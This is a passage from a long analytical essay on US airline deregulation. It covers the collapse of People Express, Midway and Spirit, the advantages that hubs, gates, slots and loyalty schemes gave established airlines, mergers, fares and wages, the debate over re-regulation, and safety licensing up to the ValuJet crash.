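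At that point People Express was flying 22 aircraft, mostly to smaller eastern cities where it had few competitors. The Christian Science Monitor's *The people at People Express say 'bye to a dream* recounts that the airline then bought 50 more from the bankrupt Braniff. Burr decided to compete directly with the largest airlines, and People Express began flying to Chicago, Dallas and Atlanta against United, American and Delta. It also bought a Boeing 747 and sold return tickets to London for less than $300.

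The big airlines matched its fares. In January 1985 American cut its lowest fare from Chicago to Los Angeles to $109, compared with an ordinary fare of $403, according to *How American Airlines weaponised data* on the aviation blog The Flying Moose. American could afford this because it did not have to offer the low fare to everybody. Its computers estimated how many people would book late at a high price, kept seats for them and sold the rest cheaply to people who booked well ahead.

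Suppose 120 people want to take a flight that costs $15,000 to run, and half of them are business travellers who would pay $250. An airline that charges everyone $99 takes in $11,880 and loses money, while one that sells 60 seats at $99 and 60 at $250 takes in $20,940. The second airline can match the cheapest fare on the route and still make a profit, as long as its business travellers do not switch to the first. People Express had trouble attracting business travellers because they could get a meal, free baggage and a more convenient schedule elsewhere.

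Burr thought the company needed to be bigger to survive. In October 1985 it agreed to pay about $300 million for Frontier Airlines, a former local service airline that was losing a fare war in Denver against United and Continental. Frontier then lost about $10 million a month. People Express lost $53 million in the first quarter of 1986 and at least as much in the second. Even if those figures included all of Frontier's losses, the rest of the company must have lost around $45 million in that half-year.

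Lorenzo's holding company, Texas Air, bought People Express and merged it into Continental at the beginning of February 1987. Before the sale, People Express had a stock market value of $192.5 million, less than two-thirds of what it had paid for Frontier, according to *People Express Airlines Inc*.

Taylor stressed the advantages of the large airlines, while The Christian Science Monitor put more weight on People Express's management. Some of the airline's mistakes had little to do with competitors. It sold more tickets than it had seats, and it trained pilots at great expense, then lost more than 200 of them to companies that paid better. But its early profits came from routes where the large airlines had mostly left it alone, and it got into trouble after it challenged them at their own airports. Better managers might have kept People Express alive as a regional airline, but it is less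 clear that they could have made it a national one.

### Midway and Southwest

Midway Airlines, whose certificate had ended the freeze on entry, lasted longer than People Express but also failed. It flew from November 1979 to November 1991. For a time it tried to attract business travellers with roomier seats. Later it bought gates and routes in Philadelphia from Eastern to build a second hub. The hub lost money, fuel prices rose after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Midway filed for bankruptcy in March 1991. It closed when Northwest withdrew an offer to buy it.

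Southwest made its first flight outside Texas in January 1979, to New Orleans, and grew into one of the country's four largest airlines. It used one type of aircraft, flew short nonstop routes and often chose airports its competitors did not want. It added cities slowly and did not reach the East Coast until 1993. According to Dempsey's figures, it made money in 1990 and 2005, when most of the large airlines had heavy losses, though the 2005 profit depended on fuel that Southwest had arranged to buy at prices set earlier.

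Southwest became the most successful low-fare airline in America despite one remaining legal barrier. Dallas-Fort Worth airport wanted the airlines' traffic to pay its debts, but Southwest had stayed at Love Field, Dallas's older airport. Jim Wright, a Fort Worth congressman, got Congress to limit flights from Love Field to Texas and its four neighbouring states. Congress did not fully remove the restriction until 2014, so for more than thirty years Southwest could not fly nonstop from its home airport to most of the country.

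Southwest's record makes it hard to argue that established airlines could always defeat a newcomer. But Southwest was an unusual newcomer because it had spent most of the 1970s building a profitable business inside Texas, where the Board could not stop it and the interstate airlines had little freedom to undercut it.

### Hubs, gates and slots

Airlines proved harder to challenge after 1978 than many economists had expected, because they had several advantages that were harder to move than aircraft, above all their hubs. The economists had reasoned that if an airline charged too much on a route, a competitor could move aircraft there, undercut its fares and leave again without losing much.

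At a hub, flights from many cities arrive at about the same time, passengers change planes, and then the planes depart. An airline that connects *n* cities to a hub can sell tickets between n(n + 1)/2 pairs of cities, counting the hub itself. With 20 cities it serves 210 pairs, and a 21st city adds 21 more.

A newcomer that flies just one of these routes can compete for only some of the passengers. Suppose a flight from the hub to Omaha carries 40 people who live near the hub or are visiting it, and 50 who have connected from elsewhere. The newcomer can offer a cheap fare to the 40 but has no connecting flights for the 50. If it wins half of the local passengers, it carries 20 people and the hub airline still carries 70.

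Hubs also benefit passengers. The 50 connecting travellers help pay for several flights a day to Omaha, which the local passengers could not support alone. It is hard to tell how much of the hub airline's advantage comes from better service and how much from the lack of competitors.

Lack of competition seems to have been part of the reason for high fares at hubs. In 1990 the GAO reported that fares were 27 percent higher at fifteen airports dominated by one or two airlines than at 38 less concentrated ones. The economist Severin Borenstein had found in *Hubs and High Fares* (1989) that an airline with a large share of the passengers at an airport could charge more on routes from it, while smaller airlines at the same airport generally could not. A large number of business travellers, who pay more everywhere, would raise a city's average fares even with plenty of competition, but would not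 by itself explain why the smaller airlines could not charge more too.

*Competition Without Apology*, in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, disputed how much harm this concentration did. It found almost no correlation between changes in concentration and changes in fares across a set of cities. In Nashville, for example, concentration increased sharply and fares fell by 7.1 percent. This gives reason to doubt that every increase in a hub airline's share raised fares, but it does not explain why fares at dominated airports were higher to begin with.

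An airline that wanted to compete with a hub airline first needed gates. Airports had signed leases of twenty years or more with the established airlines, partly to help sell airport bonds. Many of these leases gave an airline exclusive use of its gates, even when the gates were empty, and some let existing tenants block an airport's expansion. A newcomer might have to rent gates from its competitor, at the times and prices the competitor chose.

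The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Competition and Regulation in the Airline Industry* (2002) noted that most local airport commissions allocated gates without bidding. The commissions often required proof that an airline would operate in the public's best interest. This requirement resembled the Board's old necessity test, although each commission controlled only one airport rather than the whole country.

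At four crowded airports, in New York, Washington and Chicago, an airline also needed a slot, which is permission to take off or land at a particular time. In 1986 the government let airlines buy and sell slots, but it gave the existing ones free to the airlines already using them, much as it had rewarded established airlines for already being there in 1938. Newcomers mostly had to buy slots from competitors, who had a strong incentive to withhold even those they weren't using.

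### Reservations, loyalty and fare cuts

Travel agents sold most airline tickets in the early 1980s, using computer systems that American and United had developed. Each system listed its owner's flights first, and agents made most bookings from the first screen. An agent could therefore miss a newcomer's flight to Chicago even if it was the cheapest. The owners could also see which of their competitors' flights were selling and respond within days.

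The Board banned biased displays in airline-owned reservation systems in 1984, shortly before it closed. The airlines that owned the systems still charged other airlines for each booking and had the best information about the market. The ban is evidence that regulators took the problem seriously, but nobody could say how many passengers People Express lost because of the bias. The systems became much less of a barrier once people began to buy tickets on the internet in the late 1990s.

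American began its frequent-flyer scheme on May 1, 1981, the day after People Express's first flight. A traveller who had earned most of a free ticket with American had a reason to ignore a slightly cheaper competitor. The large airlines could also offer more places to earn and spend miles, including destinations like Hawaii, where a free trip was worth more to most people than one to Buffalo.

Frequent-flyer schemes worked especially well on business travellers because their employers paid for the tickets. A traveller who switched to a newcomer charging $50 less saved the employer $50 but lost the miles. Taylor thought this was perhaps People Express's most damaging disadvantage. The airline needed a few high-paying passengers on each flight, and its rivals' schemes were designed to keep those passengers.

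The established airlines could also limit their fare cuts to routes where a newcomer flew. An airline with 200 routes that meets a competitor on two of them might lose $1 million a month by halving its fares there, but it can cover the loss with profits from the other 198. The competitor, which may have only five routes, is losing money on a large part of its business. Investors who have watched one newcomer fail in this way will hesitate to finance another.

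Frequent complaints from new airlines led the Department of Transportation to propose a policy in 1998 for identifying unfair responses by established airlines to new competitors. The Transportation Research Board's *Airline Competition at Hub Airports and Complaints of Unfair Conduct* describes newcomers' reports of very aggressive reactions from the airlines based at hubs. The large airlines objected that officials would end up punishing them for lowering fares, and the department never adopted the policy.

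In 1999 the Justice Department sued American Airlines over its response to three small airlines at Dallas-Fort Worth. American had cut fares and added flights until those airlines left, then raised fares and reduced service. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2001, and an appeals court agreed in 2003, because the government had not shown that American priced below its costs. The facts are good evidence that established airlines could drive out small ones in this way. The practice was hard to prohibit because passengers paid less while it lasted.

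### The mergers of the 1980s

In 1978 Congress planned to give the Department of Justice control of airline mergers, but it later gave that power to the Department of Transportation until the end of 1988. The Department of Transportation approved nearly every merger the airlines proposed. Texas Air bought Eastern and People Express, and Delta bought Western. USAir, formerly Allegheny, bought Piedmont and Pacific Southwest, the intrastate airline whose fares had helped persuade Congress to open the industry.

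The most controversial mergers were between airlines with hubs at the same airport. Northwest bought Republic, its main competitor in Minneapolis, and TWA bought Ozark, its main competitor in St. Louis. The Department of Transportation approved both mergers in 1986 over the Justice Department's opposition, largely because it believed other airlines could easily enter if fares went up.

That belief was too optimistic, because a new airline in Minneapolis would have needed gates, local customers and a way to compete with Northwest's connecting flights. Borenstein later found that fares rose on routes affected by the Northwest merger, but he found no similar evidence for the TWA merger. The Cato Institute article concluded that the approved mergers had not substantially threatened the gains from deregulation. Both findings could be right, since fares could rise in one city while most passengers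 were still better off than in 1978.

By the early 1990s American, Delta and United had nearly 59 percent of the market, compared with 38 percent in 1979, according to Dikeman and Cash. Lorenzo had predicted in 1977 that deregulation would eventually leave a couple of very large airlines and many small ones that never amounted to much. As head of Texas Air, he later did a good deal to concentrate the industry, but his prediction about small airlines was wrong in the case of Southwest.

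Airlines' shares of the national market do not show how many airlines a passenger could choose from. If ten airlines of equal size each flew only routes that no other airline served, each would have a tenth of the national market, but every passenger would face a monopoly. If those ten merged into four that all flew every route, the national market would be more concentrated, but every passenger would have four airlines to choose from.

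According to the Heritage Foundation's *Status Report*, almost half of all passengers in 1977 flew with an airline that had at least 70 percent of the traffic on the route. By 1987 only 19.5 percent did. Econlib's encyclopedia article on airline deregulation estimated that the average number of airlines per route had risen by 25 percent despite the mergers. Much of the new competition came from the old trunk airlines. American, for example, served 50 domestic airports in 1979 and 173 in 1988.

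Cities where the mergers had left one dominant airline are not visible in these averages, and part of the improvement came from connecting flights. A passenger in a small city could now travel through one of several hubs, but a passenger living near a hub who wanted a nonstop flight might have only one airline to choose from. Borenstein (1992), in *The Evolution of U.S. Airline Competition*, warned that only a few major airlines might eventually remain. He thought the cause would probably be marketing devices that favoured large companies, more than any greater efficiency.

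### What happened to fares

In *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986), the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that if the industry had already been deregulated in 1977, travellers would have been about $6 billion a year better off and airlines would have made more money too. Much of the travellers' gain would have come from more frequent flights, which business travellers valued highly.

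To make the same comparison for later years, economists had to guess what fares the Board would have set if it had survived. They usually started with a formula in the 1978 Act, which took the Board's fares on July 1, 1977, and adjusted them for changes in the cost of flying one seat one mile:

Formula fare today = fare in July 1977 × (cost per seat-mile today ÷ cost per seat-mile in 1977)

If a ticket cost $100 in 1977 and the airlines' cost per seat-mile has since doubled, the formula gives $200. An average fare of $160 would then be 20 percent below the formula fare. Morrison and Winston estimated in their 1995 book that deregulation had reduced fares by about a fifth. Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose later compared 2011 fares with the formula and found that they were about a quarter lower.

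The formula is a rough guide to what the Board would have done. It uses the airlines' actual costs, which competition had already pushed down, so it probably gives a lower fare than a protected industry would have charged and understates the savings. But the comparison could also overstate the savings, because the formula assumes that the Board would not have changed its approach after 1977. The Board had already begun refusing to make passengers pay for very empty aircraft, and it might have become stricter or allowed more discounts.

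Dempsey, who called Morrison and Winston's estimates "consistently extraordinary", made the more basic objection that inflation-adjusted fares had been falling for decades before 1978 and fell more slowly afterwards. A chart that starts in 1978 can therefore make it look as if competition caused a decline that was already under way.

The size of this problem depends on how one extends the earlier trend. Suppose fares had been falling by 3 percent a year before deregulation and fell by 2 percent a year afterwards. After twenty years, a $100 fare would have fallen to about $67. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have fallen to about $54, so deregulation would seem to have raised fares by nearly a quarter.

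But much of the earlier decline came from replacing propeller aircraft with jets, which airlines could do only once. The decline had already slowed by the end of the regulated period. According to figures the local service airlines used to defend the Board, fares fell by only about 0.8 percent a year after inflation between 1964 and 1974. Dempsey is right that fares would probably have kept falling under the Board, but there is little reason to expect they would have fallen as quickly as in the early jet age.

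The share of seats that airlines sold is better evidence of competition's effect. It rose from about 56 percent in 1977 to about 85 percent in 2019. If the cost of flying a seat had stayed the same, this alone would have reduced the cost per passenger by about a third. Even Levine had not expected unregulated airlines to fill so many of their seats. For passengers, crowded cabins and less legroom offset part of this saving, which the average fare does not reflect.

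Fares on the same flight could also differ widely from the average. By 1992 airlines were making roughly 80,000 fare changes a day, according to *Confronting the Paradoxes*, another article in the Cato Institute's magazine, and many cheap tickets were nonrefundable and required the passenger to book early and stay over a Saturday night. Someone who had to fly the next day might pay several times as much as a passenger in the adjacent seat who had planned a family holiday in advance.

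Low-cost airlines also lowered fares for passengers on other airlines. Morrison estimated in 2001 that Southwest had saved passengers $12.9 billion in 1998, and that nearly three-quarters of this went to people flying with other airlines, which had cut their fares because Southwest flew the same route, flew nearby or might start. If that estimate is roughly right, much of the benefit of deregulation depended on one company. Southwest was already flying within Texas before the 1978 Act, but the Board's system would have kept it from expanding to other states.

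### Small cities and wages

The Air Transport Association had warned Kennedy's subcommittee that hundreds of routes to small cities would disappear. Large airlines left many of these cities, but commuter airlines usually replaced them, with subsidies where necessary. The GAO reported in 1996 that airports in small communities had about 50 percent more departures in 1994 than in 1978. Fares per mile at these airports had fallen by about 9 percent after inflation since 1979, close to the decline in large cities.

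Not all passengers considered this an improvement. Small propeller aircraft had replaced jets on many of the routes, so people had more flights but less comfortable ones. Fares rose sharply in some cities, particularly in the south-east, where there was little low-cost competition. The GAO looked only at airports that still had scheduled flights, so its findings leave out towns that had lost them entirely.

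Staff at the established airlines had more reason to regret the change. According to Kahn's review of a national airline commission's report, *Change, Challenge and Competition* (1993), average pay and benefits per employee rose by 73.8 percent between 1979 and 1992, while consumer prices rose by 93.3 percent. In real terms, the average employee was about 10 percent worse off. Kahn did not consider this a substantial reduction, but labour costs in private industry as a whole had slightly more than kept up with inflation.

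Kahn also pointed out that the industry employed 540,000 people in 1992, compared with 303,000 in 1976. Dikeman and Cash reported that airlines had dismissed more than 150,000 since 1988. Both can be true, because the growing industry hired large numbers of people while individual companies collapsed. An Eastern mechanic who lost a well-paid job in 1991 did not necessarily get an equivalent one at Southwest. Kahn admitted that the 1978 Act's promises of help for displaced workers were essentially empty.

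The averages end before the worst period for airline staff. United, Delta and Northwest all used bankruptcy after 2001 to cut wages, and in 2005 United transferred its underfunded pension plans to the federal pension insurer, which left some retirees with much less than they had been promised. Under the Board, airline unions had received part of what passengers overpaid. Competition ended much of that arrangement, and people who had planned their retirement around it bore a large share of the cost.

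### Spirit and today's market

A second wave of mergers, between 2005 and 2013, left four large airlines. Delta bought Northwest, United merged with Continental, Southwest bought AirTran, and American merged with US Airways. America West, which started flying in 1983, had merged with US Airways earlier, and its managers later ran American. By 2024 the four airlines flew about two-thirds of domestic passenger-miles, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The five largest airlines flew almost 70 percent in 1975.

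New airlines became rare. Virgin America started in 2007, and the next two of any size, Avelo and Breeze, did not start until 2021. By then the low-fare market depended heavily on a few companies that had grown in the 1990s and 2000s, including Spirit. Spirit had taken the People Express approach further, with very low fares and charges for nearly everything else. The large airlines adopted parts of this approach, including fees for checked bags and basic tickets with few privileges.

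In July 2022 JetBlue, a larger low-cost airline, agreed to buy Spirit for $3.8 billion. JetBlue argued that the combined company could compete better with the big four. The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase, and a federal judge in Boston, William Young, blocked it in January 2024. JetBlue planned to take seats out of Spirit's aircraft, and Young concluded that the purchase would hurt people who relied on Spirit's fares.

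Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November, came out in March 2025 and filed again in August. Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* argues that the airline wasted its first bankruptcy by reorganising its debts without making full use of its powers to change the business. Jet fuel then became much more expensive, and Spirit stopped flying on May 2, 2026. It had scheduled more than 4,000 flights, with nearly 810,000 seats, for the first half of that month, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down, Leaving Thousands Of Passengers Stranded* (2026). Reuters' *Spirit Airlines shutdown forces thousands of US employees to reset careers* (2026) followed some of the staff as they looked for other work.

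Spirit's lawyer apologised in bankruptcy court to the passengers Young had meant to protect, "those Americans who may now be priced entirely out" (The Mining Journal, *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget alternatives*, 2026).

It is not clear that the judge should have allowed JetBlue to buy Spirit. The merger might have saved some jobs and kept more aircraft flying in competition with the big four. But JetBlue was losing money itself, and would have had to borrow heavily for the purchase and then survive the same rise in fuel prices. It also planned to end Spirit's low-fare service, which customers kept for two more years because the judge blocked the merger. The Board would probably have let a stronger airline take over Spirit, as it did with failing trunks, and Spirit's customers would have lost their low fares that way too.

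In an open market, other low-cost airlines should be able to replace Spirit on routes worth flying. They can get aircraft and crews, but at crowded airports they also need slots. After Spirit shut down, several asked the Federal Aviation Administration to help them get Spirit's slots, according to ch-aviation's *LCCs ask US FAA to facilitate access to ex-Spirit slots*.

### The case for regulating again

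Dempsey thought the bankruptcies and losses showed that deregulation had failed. He was a law professor and vice chairman of the company that owned Frontier, a new airline that had taken the old one's name. The new Frontier went bankrupt shortly after he finished the article. No major airline had gone bankrupt under the Board. He calculated that airlines' profits averaged 2.8 percent of revenue from 1955 to 1977 and 0.5 percent from 1978 to 1987. From 2001 to 2006 the industry lost $35 billion.

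His explanation was that airlines always tend to compete away their profits. An empty seat is worthless once the aircraft leaves, and carrying one more passenger costs very little, so an airline would rather sell the seat for $50 than not sell it. Its competitors have the same incentive, and if they all do this, none earns enough to pay for its aircraft. Robert Crandall, who ran American, said that airlines behaved rationally as individuals and irrationally as a group.

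Kahn conceded part of this in his 1993 review, where he wrote that the industry had proved more prone to destructive competition than he had been prepared to predict. Airlines ordered too many aircraft in good years and could not get rid of them in bad years. But he noted that they had behaved in much the same way under the Board.

He also blamed the airlines' debts. Profit is what remains after interest payments, so an airline that borrows heavily to buy a competitor can report a loss even if its flights make money. The return on all invested money, including loans, is a fairer comparison. It averaged 6.2 percent a year from 1965 to 1977 and 6.7 percent from 1979 to 1989, on the figures in Dempsey's own table. Interest rates were much higher in the 1980s, so 6.7 percent was not a good return, but the business had not collapsed as the profit figures suggest. The early 1990s were worse by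 either measure, with negative returns four years in a row.

Losses are also a bad test of whether passengers benefited. The Board had kept failing trunks out of bankruptcy largely at passengers' expense, but after 1978 investors and employees bore more of the cost of failure. Kahn thought regulators should limit competition only if it threatened passengers in ways they could not easily detect, such as worse maintenance, and milder measures would not work.

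This answer became less convincing when taxpayers started paying too. Congress gave the airlines $5 billion after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and more than $50 billion during the pandemic, mostly to keep staff employed. In *Why Flying Is Miserable* (2023), law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argued that airlines are essential infrastructure and that the country should treat them more like public utilities. He wanted rules to protect service to smaller cities, make fares simpler and fairer, and prevent the cycle of bankruptcies and bailouts.

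Sitaraman's argument is strongest on bailouts, because a company that expects a rescue has less reason to save for a bad year. But the government could require airlines to hold more cash, or refuse to rescue their shareholders, without deciding which airlines may fly which routes. It already pays directly for flights to small places. Guaranteeing those flights by protecting profitable routes from competition would bring back the cross-subsidy that the Board's defenders used to justify keeping new airlines out.

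Other critics have wanted stronger competition policy without a new Board. The Consumer Federation of America's *Freeing Public Policy from the Deregulation Debate* argued that airlines had abused their market power, and that consumers benefited where airlines competed and suffered where they did not. The Federation did not want the government to control prices and capacity again. A former supporter of deregulation argued in *The American Prospect* (1992) that managers had proved better than officials at working out what passengers wanted, but that the market still needed officials to protect competition. This fits the record of the 1980s well. After the government stopped choosing the airlines, it approved mergers and gave away slots as if newcomers could easily enter the market.

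Kahn worried most about a proposal that looked much more modest. The commission whose report he was reviewing wanted a committee to monitor the airlines' finances and the Department of Transportation to apply the fitness test "rigorously" to new companies. That test was the part of the old licence that almost nobody had objected to. Kahn accepted that the department should make sure an airline could operate safely and would not disappear with its customers' money. But he thought officials could also use a strict test of financial fitness to keep out competitors whenever the industry was doing badly. John Robson, his predecessor at the Board and a member of the commission, called the proposal a possible "Trojan Horse" for regulation.

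Some established airlines had already tried to use the test in this way. Dempsey reports that in the early 1990s, executives at American, Delta and United urged the department to revoke the certificates of bankrupt airlines on the grounds that they were no longer fit. The bankrupt airlines were still flying, often at low fares, and closing them would have removed many seats from the market. The department let them continue. American, Delta and United all later went bankrupt themselves and kept flying throughout.

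## Safety licences and economic licences in aviation

The freeze on new trunk airlines came from the Board's economic licence. An airline also needed a safety certificate, but some of the companies that the Board turned away already had permission to fly large aircraft. World Airways and Capitol, for example, had met the government's safety requirements and were flying charters when the Board turned down their applications for scheduled service on the trunks' main routes.

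### Who made the safety rules

The two licences were not clearly separated at first, because for twenty years the Board also wrote the safety rules. Under the 1938 Act, its five members controlled both kinds of licence. A separate Air Safety Board investigated accidents, and an administrator ran the airways. Their overlapping duties caused friction, so the government reorganised them in 1940. The administrator's office, renamed the Civil Aeronautics Administration, took over most inspections and safety certificates. The Board still wrote the safety rules and took over accident investigations.

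In 1958 Congress moved the rule-making to the new Federal Aviation Agency. A 1966 law renamed it the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and put it inside a new Department of Transportation. The same law gave accident investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which opened in 1967.

| Period | Safety rules | Safety certificates | Accident investigations | Economic licences |
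|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938-40 | Board | Board | Air Safety Board | Board |
| 1940-58 | Board | Civil Aeronautics Administration | Board | Board |
| 1958-67 | Federal Aviation Agency | Federal Aviation Agency | Board | Board |
| 1967-84 | FAA | FAA | NTSB | Board |
| Since 1985 | FAA | FAA | NTSB | Department of Transportation |

The Board went on refusing new trunk airlines for twenty years after the 1958 transfer, which suggests that safety rules were not what kept them out. The 1978 Act provides better evidence, because Congress set an end date for the necessity test but left the safety certificate in place. Levine had pointed out two years earlier that none of the reform proposals he discussed would change safety regulation. New airlines were common by the early 1990s. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) counted 79 airlines with less than five years' experience that flew scheduled services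 at some point between 1990 and 1994.

### Airlines with only a safety licence

The intrastate airlines had shown much earlier that safety licensing and new entry could coexist. They had to meet federal safety rules but did not need the Board's certificate. Pacific Southwest, the largest, had no fatal accident from its first flight in 1949 until September 1978, when one of its jets collided with a small aircraft over San Diego, killing 144 people.

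The comparison has limits. These airlines flew a few short routes, mostly in good weather. A national airline would have needed more bases, more mechanics and probably more types of aircraft, all of which inspectors would have had to approve. One airline's long run without a fatal accident is also weak evidence about newcomers in general, because fatal accidents were rare for all airlines. California introduced its own economic controls in 1965, so companies needed only a safety licence for a fairly short time.

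Commuter airlines are a second case. They could enter the market freely, and their safety record was poor. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training and maintenance, without limiting the number of airlines. Rose (1991) reported in *Fear of Flying?* that passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970-78 and 1979-85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which stricter rules should have helped prevent.

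### What a new airline must pass today

A new airline still needs both a safety licence and an economic licence. The Department of Transportation grants the economic licence, and its *How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012) explains that an applicant for domestic flights has to pass only the fitness test to get it.

The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Air Carriers* lists three things the department examines. The managers must have enough experience to run the kind of airline they propose, the company must have a realistic plan and the money to carry it out, and its owners and managers must not have a record of safety violations or fraud that would put passengers at risk. American citizens must also control the company and hold at least 75 percent of the voting shares.

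Most applicants find the financial requirement the hardest to meet. According to GAO's *Certification of New Airlines* (1996), a company must have enough money to cover its start-up costs, plus a reserve equal to three months of normal operating costs. An airline expecting start-up costs of $6 million and operating costs of $4 million a month would need $18 million.

If the department is satisfied, it publishes a tentative finding. Competitors can object, as they could in Board proceedings, but only by arguing that the applicant is unfit. The department then issues a final order, which takes effect once the FAA has certificated the airline. According to the FAA's *Evidence of Economic Authority Request* (2022), the department needs at least four months to process an application.

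The FAA's process has five phases, described in FAA's *Introduction to Certification*:

1. The applicant asks for a formal application meeting, and the FAA assembles its team.
2. The applicant submits its formal application, and the FAA decides whether to accept it.
3. Inspectors check whether the airline's manuals, training and maintenance systems meet the rules on paper.
4. Inspectors watch the systems at work, including on proving flights with a real aircraft.
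5. The FAA issues the certificate, along with specifications for what the airline may do.

Applicants must meet set requirements before they can move on from some phases. The FAA introduced these "gates" in 1995, after wasting a lot of time on companies that were not ready. One applicant planned to fly only DC-9 jets but submitted a maintenance manual with instructions for replacing propellers. Inspectors spent about 1,800 hours on that applicant before the FAA gave up.

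That was close to the average for a successful application, which took 1,835 hours of inspectors' time, or roughly a year's work for one person. Such an application cost the government about $150,000 in the mid-1990s, while the applicant paid an average fee of $760. The fees were no obstacle, but the applicant also had to pay for aircraft, managers and pilots before it could sell a ticket.

Delay can make those costs much worse. AIN's *IG Concerned over FAA's Growing Backlog* (2014) reported that 1,029 applicants were waiting for certificates in October 2013, and that 138 had been delayed for more than three years. These figures include flight schools and repair stations, so they do not show how long a typical airline waited. The FAA had no standard way of deciding which applications to take first. A company can run out of money while waiting for a safety inspector, just as it could while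 waiting for the Board. In January 2024 the FAA began using a new process meant to make applicants better prepared, according to its *Guidance During the Certification Process*.

Neither the department nor the FAA considers whether the country needs another domestic airline. By law, the FAA "shall issue" a certificate to a company that it finds properly equipped and able to operate safely, even if a competitor would lose traffic. Parts of the older approach remain. For international routes, the department must still find that the service is consistent with the public convenience and necessity. When one company wants to transfer its certificate to another, the department must consider the effect on competition and on the finances of the airlines involved. The department can also limit how many aircraft a new airline may fly until the company shows that it is fit to grow.

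The department's results differ greatly from the Board's. Between January 1990 and July 1995, 180 companies applied to start large or commuter airlines, and 90 of them began flying. Another 33 had a tentative finding of fitness but had not started, mainly because they could not raise the money. Of the remaining applications, 47 had been dismissed, denied or withdrawn, and ten were pending. Of the 90 airlines that started, 33 had already stopped flying.

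### Accidents before and after 1978

Flying became much safer after deregulation. Rose reported that the accident rate per flight was 54 percent lower in the ten years after 1978 than in the ten years before. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins estimated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a randomly chosen domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971-78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979-86. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, prepared for the FAA, put the chance at about 1 in 7 million for 1987-96.

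Competition probably did not cause the fall in accident rates, which had been declining for decades as aircraft and navigation improved. Rose extended the trend from 1955-77 and found that later rates matched it closely, although those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. If competition had led airlines to skimp on maintenance, more accidents should have begun with equipment failures. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that such accidents fell by 71 percent among the old trunk and local service airlines, more than accidents overall.

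Some passengers did face greater risks. Commuter airlines replaced jets in many small cities, and in 1979-85 they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, against 0.38 for the trunks. But the commuters that replaced jets were usually the largest, which had about half the death rate of commuters as a whole, and they made fewer stops. After adjusting for this, Oster and Zorn estimated the risk per trip at 0.87 deaths per million on the large commuters and 0.60 on the jets. Driving the same routes would have killed about two people per million trips, so people who switched from driving to the more frequent commuter flights were safer.

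### The safety of new airlines

The evidence on new airlines is less reassuring, and it depends on which accidents one counts. Barnett and Higgins estimated that in 1979-86 the risk of death per flight was 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. Only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident.

Studies of all accidents, whose results depend less on a few crashes, mostly found no such gap between new and established airlines. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference for 1982-85, and the Cato Institute quoted their finding that the newcomers seemed, if anything, to spend a larger share of their resources on maintenance. The economist William Evans estimated that the newcomers had fewer than half as many accidents per flight as comparable established airlines. He suggested that inspectors had been watching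 them more closely.

The researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. Several counted World Airways as new, although it had flown charters for decades before it began scheduled flights. World had only two accidents in 1981-85, but it flew so little that its accident rate was 51 per million flights, four times the next highest in Rose's sample.

By the early 1990s, the difference in accident rates between new and established airlines was harder to dismiss. The GAO found that from 1990 to 1994 new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, against 0.36 for established ones. Nearly all of the gap came from airlines with large aircraft, where the rate was 1.35 for new airlines and 0.30 for established ones. New and established commuter airlines had almost the same rate.

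The large new airlines' rate corresponds to only four accidents. At the established airlines' rate, about one would have been expected, and the chance of four or more would have been a little over 1 percent. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the GAO's definition included accidents in which one person broke a bone, and 26 of the 29 large newcomers had no accidents. Savage likewise concluded in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that the jet airlines that started in the early 1980s were not noticeably worse than established ones, but those that started in the early 1990s were.

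FAA officials told the GAO that new airlines might be growing faster than they could train staff and maintain their aircraft. That is a reason to inspect new airlines more closely or slow their growth, but it would not have justified the Board's practice of keeping them out no matter how well they were run.

### Profits and accidents

In 1940 Tom Hardin of the Air Safety Board argued that airlines with secure businesses would be safer. Later research gives this claim some support. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower operating profits tended to have more accidents the following year. A rise in the profit margin from 5 to 10 percent was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed at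 the largest.

This effect is too small to make a good case for closed entry. According to Dempsey's figures, airlines' profits fell from 2.8 percent of revenue before 1978 to 0.5 percent in the decade after. If operating margins fell by a similar amount, Rose's estimates imply about 2 percent more accidents and 7 percent more fatal ones than there would otherwise have been. Those extra accidents would have killed people, but the overall accident rate still fell by more than half. Rose wrote that the result did not support a case for or against deregulation, and thought it might help the FAA decide which airlines to inspect.

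Other studies make the link look less certain. According to Savage, a study of American airlines from 1980 to 2002 found much the same pattern as Rose, but a study of Canadian airlines found that smaller airlines had more accidents when their profit margins were higher. Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines, described by BYU News, found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below recent levels. If that is right, guaranteeing every airline a steady, moderate profit could be the wrong way to prevent accidents.

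### ValuJet

ValuJet was a low-fare airline that started in October 1993 with two old DC-9s and had about fifty aircraft by the spring of 1996. On May 11, one of its planes caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators had ignited in the cargo hold. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had packed them without the required safety caps and marked them as empty.

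The NTSB's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. In its later safety recommendations, the NTSB repeated that the FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's maintenance or its oversight of contractors. The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported that the FAA had also failed to act on a 1988 recommendation about smoke detectors in cargo holds.

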